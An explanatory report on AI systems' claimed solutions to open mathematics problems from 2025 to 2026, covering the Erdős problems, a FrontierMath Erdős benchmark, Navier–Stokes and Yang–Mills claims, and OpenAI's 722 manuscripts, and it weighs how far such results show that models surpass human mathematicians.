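In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed, which was useful, but it had not proved anything new. Weil deleted the post.

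Seven months later, on 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, and this time the claim was correct. Bloom considers this and two other AI solutions, to problems 146 and 183 in his numbering, a watershed because all three problems were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers. He is much less impressed by many of the other AI solutions, which he says slightly modified well-known techniques to solve obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten.

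On 1 August, OpenAI followed with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, whose results came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, each with a proof in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement matches the question people were asking, and judge whether the answer matters. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

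### FrontierMath Erdős

The benchmark by Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom provides the missing data on failures. From the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the 68 conjectures he thought most difficult and interesting. He included a problem only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

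A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with one attempt, $300 of computation and 72 hours. It has no internet access but has a stored copy of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A separate program checks that the proof proves exactly the right statement and adds no assumptions.

Adamczewski and Bloom ran five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also resolved a third problem, but the team had calculated its costs at an older model's prices, and at Astra's actual prices that solution cost $405, which was over the limit. They then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets. The table covers all attempts, so its results are not a benchmark score.

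| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How small can the numbers in a set be if no two selections from it have the same sum? | Conjecture disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network that is very nearly two-colourable need infinitely many colours? | Conjecture disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many different primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set? | Conjecture proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
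| 548 | How many links force a network to contain every tree of a given size? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How fast can the number of links grow in a network that avoids a given pattern? | Conjecture proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Erdős Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive integers in which every selection of numbers has a different sum. Powers of two have this property. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, with a largest number of 8. The set 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest number is 7. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of *n* numbers, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best known construction for large sets had brought the largest number down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. The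 proof does not indicate how many numbers that set needs.

The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computation across all attempts, or about $44,000 each. Astra completed two to five attempts at each of 56 of the other 63 conjectures, 172 in total, without solving any. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) concluded that such breakthroughs were "real but still fairly uncommon".

Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. OpenAI's written proof on unit distances was 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof depended on a deep result not yet in Lean's library. A model could solve a conjecture on this list but exhaust its budget before finishing the Lean proof.

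By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. A quarter of a specialist's list of the hardest open problems in his area had been solved in about two months, though not within the benchmark's budget.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. This is one of the institute's seven Millennium Prize problems.

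On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a singularity can form. A smooth force pushes a fluid at rest, creating a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up while the fluid's total energy stays finite. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, would normally smooth this out. The large terms in the equations must cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth as the speed grows without bound. The official statement of the prize problem allows such a force.

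About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem at once and found the proof after 88 hours. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, roughly nine times as many as Samadi and colleagues used on six IOI problems. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison used for a similar estimate, the tokens would cost $6.5 million. Astra then took another 17 hours to write the Lean version.

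OpenAI's staff guided some of the work. They chose the problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They asked some groups of agents to prove the statement and others to disprove it, moved agents from other problems when this one looked promising, and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

The rumour grew out of work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, they had taken up an approach developed by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa and worked through the possibilities with Anthropic's models. On 15 August they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can produce a singularity. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* explains that their result, like OpenAI's on Navier–Stokes, uses an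 outside force. The two men alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, but said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If this happened, testing models only on open problems would not prevent such contamination, because the ideas would have entered training before anyone published them.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof from an AI model so far, if it holds up. The Lean version gave mathematicians confidence that it would. On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen considers the mismatch unlikely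 to be fatal, since he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably sound, but the Lean check does not verify the written paper. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

### 722 manuscripts

On the day of Hansen's study, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same internal model, in 372 families of related results. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that a single prompt was usually enough, with an instruction to present a full solution even if the problem was "open".

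The best-known claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, implies that no zero has a real part above 1/2. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a region that narrows with height, and the new paper claims to exclude them wherever the real part exceeds 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told Roberts, in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, that a person would receive "an instant Fields Medal", the field's highest honour, for this. The result was one of the exceptions to the fixed procedure, and people edited the paper for readability.

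Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* recounts. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, expected people to find more errors.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 of the 372 problems, about a third, had passed a Lean check. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) put the share at about 42% of the main results. The reports may count different things, or OpenAI may have added proofs in between. By either figure, most results have only written arguments to support them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of these to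 be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Reading them is slow work. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than earlier ones. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that researchers found that others had already obtained some of the results. As with Weil's ten problems, "unsolved" sometimes meant that the person or program choosing the problem had not found an existing solution.

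The manuscripts draw heavily on a few specialists. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* (2026) cites a count in which the most cited author was Osamu Fujino, an algebraic geometer at Kyoto University, with 120 citations across 37 papers. This fits either reading of the results, since people who extend a field cite its leading author, but so would a system that only supplied the last step of his programme. Specialists will have to examine each paper to determine which reading applies.

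A third announcement, on 26 October, went less well. OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem, in 1,147 pages that it would not yet release. A committee of five physicists held the proof for about a month and then published it. In its assessment, the committee mostly checked that the Lean code agrees with the claims in words. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, denies that the work solves half of the prize problem and finds few of the new ideas that the subject needs. He may be too harsh, since he has been a fierce critic of the whole enterprise, but no proof checker can answer his objection, because a correct proof is of limited use if the statement it proves misses what people wanted to know.

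### How open problems differ from a contest

A contestant knows that a problem can be solved with known methods in the time allowed, whereas someone working on an open problem can't be sure even whether to prove the statement or disprove it. Erdős expected the networks in Problem 74 to exist, and Astra proved that they do not. By this measure, solving a single open problem of Bloom's standard is stronger evidence of surpassing the best human authors than any contest score, because those authors had the chance to solve it first and did not.

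Solving an open problem is stronger evidence that a model outperforms humans if people have tried hard to solve it. Twelve finalists spent seven hours on the same AtCoder tasks, but nobody knows how many person-hours went into a typical open problem. It may be decades of work by leading specialists, or an afternoon by one person in 1975. An announcement can also make a problem look harder than it was. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi reports that after OpenAI announced its ten results in August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable solved one of the ten problems in their ordinary chat interfaces. That problem may have stayed open mainly because nobody had asked a model to solve it.

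A contest also counts every failure, whereas a company can try thousands of open problems and announce only the successes. With a 1% chance on each of 4,000 problems, it would solve about 40, and a reader who saw only those 40 could not tell whether it had tried 4,000 problems or 50. OpenAI did better in its October release by disclosing that it had tried about 4,000. If each of the 372 families corresponds to one problem, the success rate would be about 9%. But the company has not published a list of the failures, so nobody can check whether the model solved the hard problems or the neglected ones. Sutherland argues that open science requires that list.

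Solving problems is also only part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. In their open letter in September, 28 Fields medallists warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. The October papers may include some new questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and suggested that the model had come up with them. OpenAI did not reply to the magazine on this point. If the mathematicians are right, the model did a part of research that neither contests nor Bloom's list can measure. But nobody would have tried to answer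 a new question before, so answering one is weak evidence that the model is better than the people in the field.
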